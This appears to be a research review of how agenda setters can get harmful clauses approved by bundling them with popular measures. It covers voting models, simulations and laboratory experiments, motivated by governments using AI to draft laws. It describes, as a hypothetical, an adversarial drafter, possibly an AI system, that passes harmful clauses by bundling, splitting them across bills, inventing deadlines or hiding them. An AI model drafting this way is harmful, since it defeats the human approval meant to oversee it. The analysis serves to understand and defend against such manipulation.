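# Do ratifying panels accept harmful clauses in a package that they would reject alone? Experiments and experimental design

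## What is being tested, and the terms needed

A ratifying panel is a group that votes to approve or reject proposals it did not draft, such as a city council voting on ordinances from the city manager's office or a company board voting on policies from its lawyers. The drafter, also called the agenda setter in political science, writes the proposal and decides what goes into it. If the panel cannot amend the text, it faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This gives the drafter power that depends little on persuasion, because a provision that the panel would reject on its own may pass if the same document contains something the panel wants.

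American legislatures have long dealt with this. Lawyers there call the unwanted provision a rider. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006) reports that more than forty state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, partly to keep riders out.

It is much less clear how much more often a panel accepts a harmful clause when popular measures accompany it, especially when an adversarial drafter chose those measures to get the clause accepted. No experiment appears to have combined a voting panel, an adversarial drafter and a clause that the experimenters know to be harmful. The evidence has to come from related work: mathematical models, laboratory committees, survey experiments, real votes, and tests of whether readers notice a planted clause. These studies use words like "harm" and "acceptance" in different senses, so these terms need to be defined first.

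### Why the question arises for AI drafters

Some governments have begun to hand the drafting of rules to software, while people still vote on them. In April 2025 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an AI system for researching, drafting and evaluating laws. The system would speed up the legislative process by up to 70 percent, according to the Dubai Media Office's official account, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from agency records and interviews with staff, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, and one employee came away expecting the job to become proofreading.

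That leaves human approval as the check. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* (2026), found no regulations that limit the use of AI to write laws or require a human drafter. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reports that when a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, accused colleagues of submitting AI-written resolutions, one of them replied that technology "does not cast a vote". He was right, but his reply is reassuring only to the extent that voting keeps bad provisions out.

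Nothing in these cases suggests a hostile drafter. From here on, an "adversarial drafter" is a person, an AI system, or a person using one, that wants the harmful clause passed and chooses everything else in the proposal to that end. Such a drafter needs to know what the panel members want. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, find that an antagonist with complete information about the voters can secure the minority position on almost every issue just by choosing which issues to bundle together. Complete information would be hard for a human clerk to get, but it may be easier to get with a drafting tool. McQue describes a commercial product, FiscalNote's PolicyNote, that helps to draft legislation and also forecasts how bills will fare.

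### Packages, defaults and the bundling effect

A harmful clause is a provision that the panel would reject if it voted on the clause alone and fully understood it. Other standards of harm come up below. Companion measures are the popular provisions that the drafter puts in the same proposal. In a package vote the panel accepts or rejects the whole proposal, while in an item-by-item vote it decides on each provision separately.

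Gilbert illustrates the difference with an example in which ten legislators consider two unrelated measures, A and B. Three of them control the drafting and like both measures. The other seven like A and dislike B. Each number is a person's gain or loss compared with leaving the law as it is.

| | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Each of the three drafters | 3 | 5 | 8 |
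| All ten added up | 44 | −13 | 31 |

In an item-by-item vote, A passes unanimously and B fails, three to seven. In a package vote, both pass unanimously because the seven who oppose B prefer a net gain of 1 to nothing. B is the harmful clause and A is the companion measure.

The bundling effect is the acceptance rate of the harmful clause in a package vote minus its acceptance rate when the panel votes on it alone. If 60 out of 100 panels pass the package and 15 out of 100 pass the clause by itself, the bundling effect is 45 percentage points. Subtracting the standalone rate accounts for panel failures that the companion measures did not cause, such as passing an obscurely worded clause because the panel misread it.

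The default is what happens if the panel votes no, including whether the popular measures can come back. The panel's best vote can depend on it. In Gilbert's example, the three drafters gain 3 each from A alone, so if the package failed they would have good reason to bring A back without B, and the seven would then get 5 each instead of 1. A panel that expected this should vote no. It votes yes only if it believes that a no vote would kill A or delay it too long. That belief is sometimes reasonable late in a session. Gilbert quotes a textbook on state legislatures according to which 30 to 40 percent of a session's bills may receive final approval in the last week.

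The belief is even more reasonable when the drafter is adversarial. If the drafter cares only about B and included A as bait, a no vote may well eliminate A along with B. The panel is then choosing between 1 and 0, and voting yes is sensible by its own standards. Participants' best vote therefore depends on what happens after a no vote. If an experiment doesn't tell them, a high acceptance rate is hard to interpret as a mistake.

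### Three standards of harm

Under the definition of a harmful clause, the panel's own majority determines whether a clause is harmful (the majority standard). A study could instead test whether the clause lowers the panel's total payoff, the sum of what all members gain and lose (the payoff standard), or whether it hurts people outside the panel (the outsider standard). The same clause can be harmful under one standard but not another.

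A small change to Gilbert's example separates the majority standard from the payoff standard. If each of the three drafters gains 10 from B instead of 5, the other seven still lose 4 each, and B still fails three to seven on its own. But the drafters now gain 30 in total while the others lose 28, so the majority would reject a clause that raises the group's total payoff by 2.

The opposite disagreement is also possible. Suppose a clause gives two members of a three-person panel 1 unit each and leaves the third 10 units worse off. It passes two to one on its own, so it is harmless by the majority standard, but it lowers the total by 8.

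An example of a harmful clause under the outsider standard is one that lets a town discharge its waste water upstream of a neighbouring town. Every member of the town council saves on the water bill, so the clause would pass unanimously by itself and raise the panel's total payoff, but the people who drink the water have no vote. Gilbert makes a similar point about legislators, who may trade votes to please powerful interest groups and leave most of their constituents worse off.

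A study's design largely determines which standard it can apply. Real votes show majorities but rarely show how much each voter gained or lost. Researchers who know or stipulate the payoffs can apply both the majority standard and the payoff standard, and they should report both results. Jones and colleagues score their simulated packages by both standards and note that the results are opposite for many sets of preferences.

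The outsider standard is probably closest to what worries people about AI-drafted policy, but it fits the bundling effect least well. If every panel member would vote for the waste-water clause on its own, the drafter does not need companion measures, and the bundling effect is zero however great the damage. Bundling matters for harm to outsiders only when enough panel members care about the outsiders, or answer to them, to reject the clause alone. "Harmful" therefore means harmful by the majority standard unless a study uses another.

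### Three routes to a yes vote

Suppose a panel has passed a package containing a clause it would have rejected alone. This could have happened in at least three ways.

Members may have noticed the clause and accepted it to get the rest of the package. The seven legislators in the table above do this. They know exactly how much they lose from B, and they accept it to get A. Giving them a clearer summary of B would change nothing. The power to strike B out would help, since A has a majority of its own and would pass without B, and the total payoff would then be 44 instead of 31. A credible promise that A will return after a no vote would have much the same effect.

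Alternatively, different members may have wanted different parts, so that a majority formed for the whole package. Gilbert illustrates this with three legislators and three projects. Each legislator values her own project at 20 and the other two at −2 and −3. Each project would therefore lose a separate vote by one to two, but a bill containing all three passes unanimously because it leaves every legislator 15 better off. This is called logrolling, where one member supports another's item in return for support on her own.

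Members of such a coalition also bear losses from the parts they dislike, so this route can look similar to the previous one. In practice, the two differ in what happens when someone splits the package. In the table, splitting saves the popular measure and removes the harmful one. In the logroll, no part has a majority of its own, so splitting leaves all three legislators with nothing. All three projects count as harmful by the majority standard, yet the item-by-item vote that protects the seven legislators would deprive these three of a combined gain of 45.

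Coalitions can also do damage. In another version of the example, the third legislator values the first two projects at −20 and −30. The other two legislators pass just those projects, gaining 35 between them and leaving her 50 worse off. Gilbert suggests that bargaining could prevent this. The third legislator would offer up to the equivalent of 50 to stop the deal, and one of her colleagues would abandon it for anything over 17, so the deal should collapse if there is time to talk and she has something to offer. A voting threshold above two-thirds would also protect her, but it could block useful bargains.

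Gilbert wants courts to tolerate logrolls and strike down riders. He calls B a rider if the drafters would have offered A anyway, and calls the package a logroll if they offer A only in return for votes on B. An adversarial drafter who has no interest in A, and includes it only to win votes for B, therefore seems to produce a logroll, which courts would tolerate under his approach. Whatever the distinction's merits for courts, researchers should not use it to choose cases for an experiment on harmful clauses.

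Finally, members may not have noticed the clause. In November 2004 someone slipped a provision into a US Senate spending bill that would have let two committee chairmen see any American's tax returns, and the majority leader said he did not know who had done it. A more recent case involved an AI drafter and no apparent ill will. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) used the chat history of the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, to show that he wrote many of the city's ordinances with ChatGPT. The council approved one of them, a set of water rules with a fee schedule, almost verbatim. The city's water superintendent had read the ordinance beforehand, but when asked about it later, he did not recognise a $50 inspection fee and said a $25 annual fee was an error because it should have been a one-time charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT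 to draft a data center ordinance*. The manager maintains that every ordinance gets human review, but the superintendent's answers suggest that reviewers may still miss individual clauses.

The natural remedies for this route are time to read, plain summaries and a marked list of changes. None of these would have changed how the seven legislators or the three logrollers voted. An item-by-item vote helps only if whoever divides the document finds the clause and lists it separately. Gilbert adds that splitting can make things harder to understand, because a legislator who sees half of a bargain may vote against it without realising that it was given in exchange for something she wanted. Writing about ballot initiatives, Cooter and Gilbert similarly would separate provisions that voters judge independently and allow them together when support for one depends on whether the other becomes law.

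This is why we can learn so little from an acceptance rate alone. Gilbert's seven legislators and three drafters vote ten to none for a package that most of them would like to cut in half. His three logrollers vote three to none for one that they would be foolish to cut. Kingsland's council also voted three to none for an ordinance on data centres that ChatGPT had mostly written, after one member praised the work and said he did not know who had put it together. We can't tell from these unanimous votes whether to split the package, leave it alone or read it again. To tell the routes apart and divide the bundling effect between them, a researcher also needs to know how each member values each provision and whether each member knew the clause was there.

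That information is scarce outside the laboratory. Briffault, in *The Single-Subject Rule*, doubts that courts can reliably identify logrolls and riders, or that either is as harmful as the rule's champions assume. Gilbert is more hopeful but concedes that judges would have to make educated guesses about what legislators wanted. Laboratory researchers can often avoid guessing by paying participants according to the outcome of the vote, a method known as induced preferences. They then know in advance what each provision is worth to each participant.

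## Theory and simulation: how much harm a package can carry

When researchers know what each provision is worth to each panel member, they can calculate which packages should pass and how harmful a clause can be before its package fails. Several models do this for panels whose members have read everything and vote in their own interest.

### The setter model

The usual starting point is the model of public spending in Romer and Rosenthal (1978), *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In the model, an official wants the largest possible budget and needs a majority of voters to approve it. The voters can only accept or reject the official's figure. If they reject it, spending reverts to a default already set by law, such as last year's budget or zero. A voter accepts if the proposal leaves her at least as well off as the default.

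The official will propose the largest budget that a majority prefers to the default, which may be far more than a majority would choose freely. The official can get more when the default is worse. Suppose the deciding voter would ideally spend 100 and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. She will accept anything up to 120 if the default is 80, and anything up to 200 if the default is zero.

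Romer and Rosenthal prove this under more general conditions and illustrate it with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the voters will pay for a new one. If it is bad enough, they approve more than any of them wants to spend. Congress was then considering bills to make federal agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that this could backfire, because an agency that writes the proposal can use the default of zero as a threat.

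The model applies to packages if values are additive, meaning that each member values a package at the sum of the values she places on its separate provisions. A member then votes yes if she gains more from the companion measures than she loses from the harmful clause. The drafter proposes the package it likes best among those a majority would accept.

In the spending model, the law sets the default and the official can't change it, but a drafter of packages often can. If the drafter ties a popular measure to a harmful clause, a panel that votes no also loses the popular measure, at least for the time being.

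### Five members and one harmful clause

Suppose an adversarial drafter wants a five-member panel to pass clause H, which lowers each member's payoff by 3. The drafter has two other measures to package with H. Measure A raises every member's payoff by 2. Measure B raises the payoffs of members 1, 2 and 3 by 2 each and lowers those of members 4 and 5 by 1 each.

| | A | B | H | H and A | H, A and B |
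|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1–3, each | 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Members 4–5, each | 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Vote | 5–0 | 3–2 | 0–5 | 0–5 | 3–2 |
| All five added up | 10 | 4 | −15 | −5 | −1 |

H fails unanimously both alone and with only A attached, but passes 3–2 with both A and B attached. The bundling effect is 100 percentage points, since the full package always passes and H alone never does.

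The package gives the panel a total payoff of −1. If the panel voted on each item separately, A and B would pass and H would fail, for a total of 14. Even the three members who vote for the package would then get 4 each instead of 1. They vote for it because the drafter hasn't offered them separate votes.

If H costs each member h instead of 3, members 1–3 each get 4 − h from the package, so they accept it whenever h is below 4. The total payoff is 14 − 5h, which is negative once h exceeds 2.8. When h is between 2.8 and 4, the panel approves a package that leaves its members worse off in total than passing nothing.

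The two limits are what A and B together are worth to the median member, whose vote decides the outcome (4), and to the average member (2.8). The gap comes entirely from B, because A is worth the same to everyone. A package of A and H can therefore pass only if it leaves the panel better off than passing nothing. A drafter who wants to do net damage needs at least one measure like B, which concentrates its benefits on a bare majority, so the most widely popular measures don't necessarily allow the most net damage.

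A stricter voting rule would change the drafter's choice. If the package needed four votes out of five, the drafter would need member 4 or 5, and A and B together are worth only 1 to either of them. The drafter would do better to drop B and attach H to A alone, which could carry a harm of up to 2 per member.

### When the popular measures can return

So far, a no vote has meant losing A and B for good. Suppose instead that, after a rejection, there is a probability q that A and B return without H and pass. Members 1–3 then compare a certain gain of 1 from the package with an expected gain of 4q from rejecting it, so they should reject it if q exceeds 1/4.

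More generally, if A and B have a chance q of returning, the package can carry a harm of up to 4(1 − q) per head. The limit falls from 4 to 2 when q is one half, and to 0.4 when q is nine in ten. The same formula covers delay. If A and B are certain to return but will have lost half their value by then, the limit is again 2.

When H lowers each member's payoff by 3, members 1–3 are right, by their own payoffs, to accept the package if q is 0.1 and wrong if it is 0.6. An adversarial drafter can exploit this without making A and B unavailable, just by getting members 1–3 to believe that A and B probably won't come back. All three must believe it, because a 3–2 majority is lost if one member switches.

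### A drafter who opposes the majority on everything

The drafter in this example wants one clause, whereas Jones and colleagues study an opponent who has no vote and takes the unpopular side of every issue. In their model, each voter gains or loses 1 from each issue. A small example has five voters and three issues.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
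| Voter 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Voter 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Voter 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Vote | 4–1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 3–2 |

The package passes even though a majority opposes two of its three parts. Its total payoff is 1, so it is better than nothing, but passing issue 1 alone would have produced 3.

Jones and colleagues calculate that even a lopsided vote for a package guarantees very little about support for its individual issues. Suppose 21 voters unanimously approve a package of 15 issues. Each must like at least 8 of the issues, which makes at least 168 individual approvals. An issue can collect 10 approvals and still lack a majority, so 15 issues can absorb 150 approvals without any of them passing. That leaves at least 18 approvals, and an issue that already has 10 can take only 11 more, so at least two issues must have majority support. The other 13 might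 all fail if the panel voted on them separately.

A unanimous vote guarantees that no voter is worse off than under the default, provided everyone understood the package. It is good evidence about the payoff standard but poor evidence about the majority standard.

These examples are hand-made, and real preferences may never line up so conveniently. Jones and colleagues therefore built 1,000 simulated committees from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. Each committee had 31 members: 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others. The survey supplied their positions on 11 issues, including a ban on assault-style weapons, a universal basic income and free trade agreements. For each committee, a computer searched for the division of issues into packages that best served the hostile drafter.

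In all 1,000 committees, the drafter could defeat the majority on more than half of the issues. It usually won on seven or eight of the 11, and in one committee on ten. The choice of data probably made this easier, because the researchers dropped the four issues with the most consensus to keep the search manageable, and narrow majorities are easier to overturn. They also discarded everyone who was neutral on any of the 11 issues. The 844 respondents who remained, out of 8,280, had an opinion on all 11 and may not resemble the members of a town council.

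A bigger obstacle to using this result here is that the drafter wins whenever the majority loses, and the majority can lose by rejecting something it wants. In the committee where the drafter won on ten issues, it won by getting popular measures rejected. In another example from the paper, seven voters unanimously reject a nine-part package because each of them likes only four parts, even though seven of the parts have majority support.

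Defeating popular measures is a different harm from passing a bad clause, and the two may call for opposite responses. A panel that learned to distrust packages and reject more of them would approve fewer harmful clauses, but it would also lose more of the measures it wanted. The figure of 1,000 out of 1,000 therefore shows that a well-informed drafter can frustrate a majority, but it doesn't measure how often such a drafter could get a harmful clause approved.

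Another of their constructions has 13 voters and 21 issues, of which 11 are popular and 10 unpopular. If the drafter puts only the 10 unpopular issues in one package, it passes 10–3. Each voter in the majority likes just over half of the package, though no single part has majority support. This is logrolling on a larger scale, so removing all the popular measures from a package doesn't always stop the harmful clauses.

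In the simulation, randomly assembled packages did a little good on average. The harm came from letting an opponent of the majority choose which clauses to combine. Evidence about ordinary packages may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of adversarial ones.

### Splitting a policy across several bills

Câmara and Eguia (2017) show in *Slicing and Bundling* that whether dividing packages helps depends on who divides them. In their model, the proposer can cut a policy into parts and distribute the parts among several bills.

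In their main example, three voters consider policies on education, gun control and taxes. Each voter gains 3 from a different policy and loses 2 from each of the other two. Each policy fails 1–2 when voted on alone. A bill containing all three gives each voter −1 and fails 0–3. The proposer can pass any two policies by packaging them, but the third must then be voted on alone and fails.

Now the proposer cuts each policy in half and writes three bills, each combining halves of two different policies. The first contains half of the education policy and half of the gun policy. Two voters gain 0.5 each from it and the third loses 2, so it passes 2–1. The other two bills also pass 2–1, each with a different majority. Across the three bills, each voter gains 0.5 twice and loses 2 once, for a total of −1. The panel has enacted the same programme that it would have rejected unanimously as a single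 bill.

Câmara and Eguia assume that these voters know everything and think strategically. The bills still pass because the list is fixed and the value of one bill doesn't depend on the others. When the last bill comes up, each voter can do no better than judge it on its merits. Everyone knows this, so the vote on the second-last bill can't affect the vote on the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. All three voters would gain from a pact to reject everything, but on each bill two of them would gain by breaking it.

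Câmara and Eguia show that when the whole programme would fail as one bill but some smaller bill could pass, a simple majority ends up no better off than if nothing had passed. If a majority still gained, the proposer could have added more of what the proposer wanted. In the five-member example, a drafter free to choose the size of H would likewise set it just below 4, leaving members 1–3 with almost no gain.

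Splitting H across several bills can increase the total harm further. Give the five-member panel a measure C that mirrors B, with a gain of 2 for each of members 3, 4 and 5 and a loss of 1 for each of members 1 and 2. Adding C to a single bill leaves the limit at 4 a head. But if the drafter can attach a third of H to each of A, B and C as separate bills, each bill passes as long as its share of H harms each member by less than 2, so the total harm can approach 6 a head. Four members then end up about 3 worse off than if they had passed nothing. This works only for clauses that can be divided. A drafter can divide a permission to discharge waste water by volume or by year, but can't easily divide the dismissal of an auditor.

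Câmara and Eguia offer two remedies for the case where voters rank all the policies in the same order and agree on which are worse than nothing. Every voter is at least as well off if bills need unanimous approval, or if the proposer may submit only one bill. They present the second remedy as a theoretical argument for omnibus bills, which seems to contradict the single-subject rules in state constitutions. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a separate vote on the whole of H protects a panel that understands H, while several votes on bills that the drafter has composed may protect it less than a single vote would.

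### Members who look ahead

All of these drafters write their proposals once. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, find that when proposals come one after another, voters may gain nothing from foreseeing where the sequence is going.

In Ali and colleagues' model, the drafter makes a known number of proposals. Whatever passes becomes the default for the next round, and the policy in place after the last round takes effect. Earlier theorists had concluded that far-sighted voters would restrain the drafter, but their models generally made the drafter fix its proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues let the drafter choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote.

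They illustrate this with four policies, w, x, y and z, which the drafter ranks in that order from best to worst. The default is z. A majority of voters prefers y to z, another prefers x to y, and another prefers w to x. In the version with three voters, all three prefer z to w, but the drafter still gets w in three rounds by proposing y, then x, then w.

Voters who foresee this still accept y because rejecting it would not keep them at z. If they reject y, the drafter will use the two remaining rounds to move from z to y and then from y to x. If they accept it, the drafter will use those rounds to move from y to x and then from x to w. The vote on y is therefore a choice between ending at x and ending at w, and a majority prefers w.

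The drafter can do this whenever every policy other than its favourite has an alternative that both the drafter and some majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that packaging money or local favours with any proposal is enough to meet this condition, because the drafter can always take something from one member and share it with the rest. Under simple majority rule, the drafter can then get everything it wants within three rounds.

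The drafter's outcome depends heavily on whether reconsideration has a deadline. Without one, the drafter in the four-policy example gets only y. In general, Ali and colleagues find that the drafter does at least as well with several rounds and a known deadline as with a single round, and at least as well with a single round as with no deadline. They point out that a drafter may gain from inventing a deadline.

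Another round of proposals doesn't by itself raise q, the chance that A and B return without H. An adversarial drafter has no reason to offer A and B without H, and if nobody else may make proposals, the drafter can include H again each time the five-member panel rejects it. The panel needs someone else who can propose A and B without H.

A drafter who doesn't know the members' preferences faces a different problem, because the drafter learns something about them from each rejection. Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, uses school budgets in New York State as an example. About 750 districts vote each year. If voters reject a budget, officials can submit a revised one, and if that also fails, spending can't rise. Between 2015 and 2019, voters rejected at most 2.4 percent of first proposals in any year, but between 16.7 and 33.3 percent of revised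 ones.

Evdokimov shows that letting officials revise a rejected budget can strengthen them, even though voters could hold out for something better. An official who sees a large budget fail infers that voters want little and proposes a small one. Voters who want a substantial increase may therefore accept a budget that is too large for fear of getting one that is too small. Requiring more votes for approval can make this threat worse.

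Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, find that bargaining with a single veto player can have more than one outcome. In some equilibria the veto player's private knowledge removes most of the proposer's power, and in others the proposer does as well as if it could commit in advance. Both models concern how much of one thing to approve, so they apply to packages only by analogy, but they give little support to the idea that a panel can protect itself just by keeping its preferences secret.

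### Where the assumptions matter

The five-member example treats the value of each provision as independent of the others. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption, called separability, and cite evidence that it holds more often than not. When it fails, a standalone vote on a clause may not show whether members would object to it within the package. A council might reject permission to discharge waste water but sensibly accept it together with a new treatment plant. The difference between the two votes would look like a bundling effect, even though the plant had made the clause less harmful. Another provision can also make a clause more harmful. Letting a mayor hire without advertising posts may matter little until another provision doubles the staff. To isolate the effect of packaging, researchers should choose companion measures that don't change what the clause does.

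Jones and colleagues also assume that every issue matters equally to every voter, which makes packages look safer than they are. Their result that a unanimously approved package must contain something a majority supports depends on this assumption. In Gilbert's example, three logrollers each care far more about their own project than about the other two, so they unanimously pass a bill in which no project has majority support.

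Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, study voters who weight issues unequally. If all voters share the same set of weights, some package with majority support, or at least a tie, matches the majority view on issues carrying more than half of the total weight. With just two different sets of weights, this guarantee fails, and every such package may be arbitrarily far from what majorities want issue by issue.

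Baharav and colleagues find that if majorities average at least three-quarters, after weighting, the package made up of every popular position can't lose to its exact opposite. This doesn't stop an adversarial drafter, who can instead ask the panel to choose between the default and a mixture of popular and unpopular positions. In the five-member example, the weighted average is about 93 percent and H still passes.

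Sincere voting is a safer assumption when there is only one package, because a member who faces a single take-it-or-leave-it offer has no reason to vote against her own preference. Even then, laboratory committees don't always behave as the setter model predicts. The assumption is stronger when members can make deals, as in Gilbert's bargaining example. Members 4 and 5 together lose 4 from the package, and any of members 1–3 would switch sides for slightly more than 1. The drafter might respond by adding another sweetener, so bargaining makes H harder to pass but doesn't rule it out.

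Jones and colleagues say that their antagonist needs total information, which is plausible for reversing ten issues out of 11. A drafter who wants one clause needs much less information. Suppose the drafter is 90 percent sure of winning each of members 1–3, independently, and expects the others to vote no. The package then has a 73 percent chance of passing. Adding something that makes member 4 equally likely to agree raises that chance to 95 percent. Uncertainty forces the drafter to include more companions or ask for less harm, to a degree that depends on how well the drafter, or an AI system in its place, can estimate what members want.

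All these models also assume that members know H is there and how much they lose from it. The limit of 4 a head applies to the loss that members 1–3 perceive. If the whole panel thinks that each member loses 1 from H when the loss is 10, the drafter doesn't need B. H and A pass 5–0, and each member loses a net 8. The models set no limit on the harm from a clause that nobody notices.

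## Laboratory committees facing take-it-or-leave-it offers

In the setter model, a member votes for any proposal that leaves her even slightly better off than the default. People in laboratory committees often hold out for more, so a drafter who expects this has to ask for less. The more they hold out for, the less harm a package can contain and still win approval from members who understand it.

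Researchers induce preferences in these experiments by giving each committee member a private payment chart. The outcomes usually have neutral labels, so that members' opinions about taxes or defence don't affect their votes. In *Experiments in Political Economy*, Palfrey (2014) credits the economist Charles Plott with bringing the method from market experiments to voting in the 1970s. In the landmark study by Plott and Morris Fiorina, 65 five-member committees chose among points on a blackboard, and each member's pay depended on the point chosen.

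The experimenter can then calculate what a committee should choose if anyone may make proposals, and what a setter should obtain if only the setter may. In the earlier spending example with a default of zero, these figures are 100 and 200. If committees with a setter end at 150 on average, the setter has about half the predicted power. Without the payment charts, the experimenter could not rule out that the voters wanted 150.

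### A monopoly on proposals

In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1983) tested a version of economist William Niskanen's model, in which a government bureau makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a legislature.

Palfrey describes three procedures that Eavey and Miller compared. In the first, the setter made a single proposal, and if it failed, the session ended and a predetermined default took effect. In the second, only the setter could make proposals, but could make another after a rejection. In the third, the setter had no special power. The setter knew what every option was worth to every member, while the members knew only their own payments.

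Committees under the open procedure tended to choose the median member's favourite option, as in earlier experiments. Setters moved the outcome toward their own preferred option, but offered members considerably more than the minimum the model predicts. Eavey and Miller conclude that someone with a monopoly on proposals can bargain with a voting body but not dictate to it.

This is good news for panels, with some reservations. The setters asked for less than they could have obtained according to the model, perhaps because they feared a refusal or because they disliked taking advantage of people in the same room. An adversarial drafter would also fear a refusal, but probably wouldn't mind taking advantage of the panel. Also, if a setter never makes a harsher offer, we can't tell whether members would have refused it.

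The committees could also talk and haggle at length. This may explain why setters with one proposal did no better than setters with several, since sounding out members before the formal offer in effect gave a setter several tries. Palfrey notes that the transcripts show how much persuasion mattered and that participants had no chance to gain experience. In 2014 he knew of no attempt to replicate the experiment with current methods.

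The same two researchers ran another experiment, which Palfrey also describes, to test whether fairness could override the usual prediction. One member of each three-person committee controlled the proposals, and the predicted option differed from the one that gave everyone a reasonable payment. Eight of ten committees chose the fair option and two chose the predicted one. Five-person committees behaved similarly, though their choices varied somewhat more.

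Salant and Goodstein later proposed that members ignore gains below some threshold, an explanation that doesn't involve fairness. They estimated the threshold from their own experiment and applied it to the earlier committees. With that threshold, only the predicted option and the fair option were stable.

The two explanations matter differently to an adversarial drafter. If members object to unfairness, it helps the drafter to conceal how much it stands to gain. If they ignore small gains, the drafter just needs a larger sweetener. Members 1–3 of the five-member panel in the previous section gain only 1 each from the package of H, A and B. They might not bother to vote for so little, but adding another popular measure could win their votes.

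A second drafter, who could offer A and B without H, is an obvious remedy for a monopoly. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, tried competing proposers in three-person committees. Her results suggest that duplicating a bureau's functions isn't enough by itself. Advocates of competition tend to assume that bureaus will compete if given the opportunity, but a panel with two drafters would need some reason to think the second wants to undercut the first.

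### When members cannot see the proposal

The members of these committees knew what each option was worth to them. Lupia (1994), in *The effect of information on voting behavior and electoral outcomes*, studied voters who lacked that knowledge. He ran four experiments of 40 elections each with undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In each experiment, one student was the setter throughout and the others voted. An average of six or seven people voted in each contested election.

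The outcomes were points on a scale from 0 to 999. Each participant had an ideal point and earned less the further the outcome was from it. Everyone knew the default. The setter, whose ideal point changed with every election, could propose an alternative or leave the default in place.

Each experiment had ten elections in each of four conditions. In the first condition, voters saw the proposal. In the other three they knew only that the setter had made one. Proposing was free in the first two conditions, but the setter had to pay a fee of 10 units of laboratory money in the third and 20 in the fourth.

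A setter would pay the fee only for a change worth more than the fee, so voters could infer that a proposal was probably far from the default. Lupia told them the width of the zone around the default within which no proposal could repay the setter, which was 100 units for the lower fee and 200 for the higher one. A voter whose ideal point was close to the default could therefore conclude that any proposal was worse for her than the default.

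Lupia counted a vote as correct if it went to the option actually closer to the voter's ideal point. He counted an outcome as correct if the winning option paid the median voter more than the losing one.

| | Elections with a proposal | Correct votes | Correct outcomes, where there was a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters see the proposal | 38 of 40 | 95% | 35 of 38 (92%) |
| Hidden, no fee | 38 of 40 | 67% | 20 of 38 (53%) |
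| Hidden, fee of 10 | 27 of 40 | 66% | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Hidden, fee of 20 | 17 of 40 | 85% | 16 of 17 (94%) |

When voters could not see the proposal and there was no fee, they chose the right outcome about half the time. Two-thirds of individual votes were correct, but voters with the same limited information probably make the same mistakes, so a majority vote doesn't cancel them out. The lower fee did not make individual votes more accurate. With the higher fee, outcomes were as good as when voters could read the proposal, and Lupia concludes that knowing the fee was an effective substitute for complete information.

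That conclusion is based on 17 elections. Every group completed the conditions in the same order, with the higher fee last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The clue was most useful to voters near the default, who should always have voted no. They did so 39 times out of 58, and two students made 17 of the 19 mistakes.

A panel that faces a package would learn less from such a clue. The drafter's effort shows that somebody wants the package badly, but not whether they want it for the popular measures or for the harmful clause. Software that makes drafting easy also brings the panel closer to the condition with no fee.

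Lupia (1992) showed in theory that when voters are uncertain what a proposal contains, a setter with a monopoly has no reason to moderate it and will propose exactly what he or she wants. In Lupia's first three experiments, setters did this with only 19 of their 68 hidden proposals. Voters learned their earnings after every election and knew that the same person would propose next time, so they could punish a setter who had exploited them, and setters became reluctant to propose anything extreme.

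In the fourth experiment, Lupia withheld the results until the end, and the setter proposed his or her own ideal point 13 times out of 14. The change is striking, but one student made all 14 proposals, and Lupia had also given that student more information about the voters. If the effect is real, the prospect of later discovery can restrain a drafter even when nobody reads the text beforehand. It would do little against a drafter who needs only one clause to pass, or whose clause does damage that the panel never traces back to it.

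### How much members refuse

To tell whether a setter makes generous offers out of generosity or fear of rejection, researchers need to see what happens to greedy offers. Experiments on dividing money include many greedy offers. In Frechette, Kagel and Morelli's *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (2003), groups of three at Ohio State University divided $30. Every member wrote a proposal, a computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it without amendments. A proposal needed two votes to pass. After a rejection, the group started again with new proposals.

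The prediction comes from a model by Baron and Ferejohn. The members are in identical positions before a round begins, so each can expect $10 from it on average and should accept $10 now. The proposer needs only one other vote, and so should offer $10 to one member and nothing to the other, keeping $20.

Proposers kept between 49 and 55 percent of the money in the proposals that passed, less than the predicted 67 percent. Their share hardly changed when some members controlled more votes than others, as long as any two members still made a majority.

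Members almost always refused less than $10, as they should have. But inexperienced members also refused 26 percent of offers between $10 and $14.49, and experienced members refused 6 percent. These refusals were probably concentrated at the bottom of that range, because proposals that demanded the full $20 passed only about half the time among inexperienced participants and about a third of the time among experienced ones.

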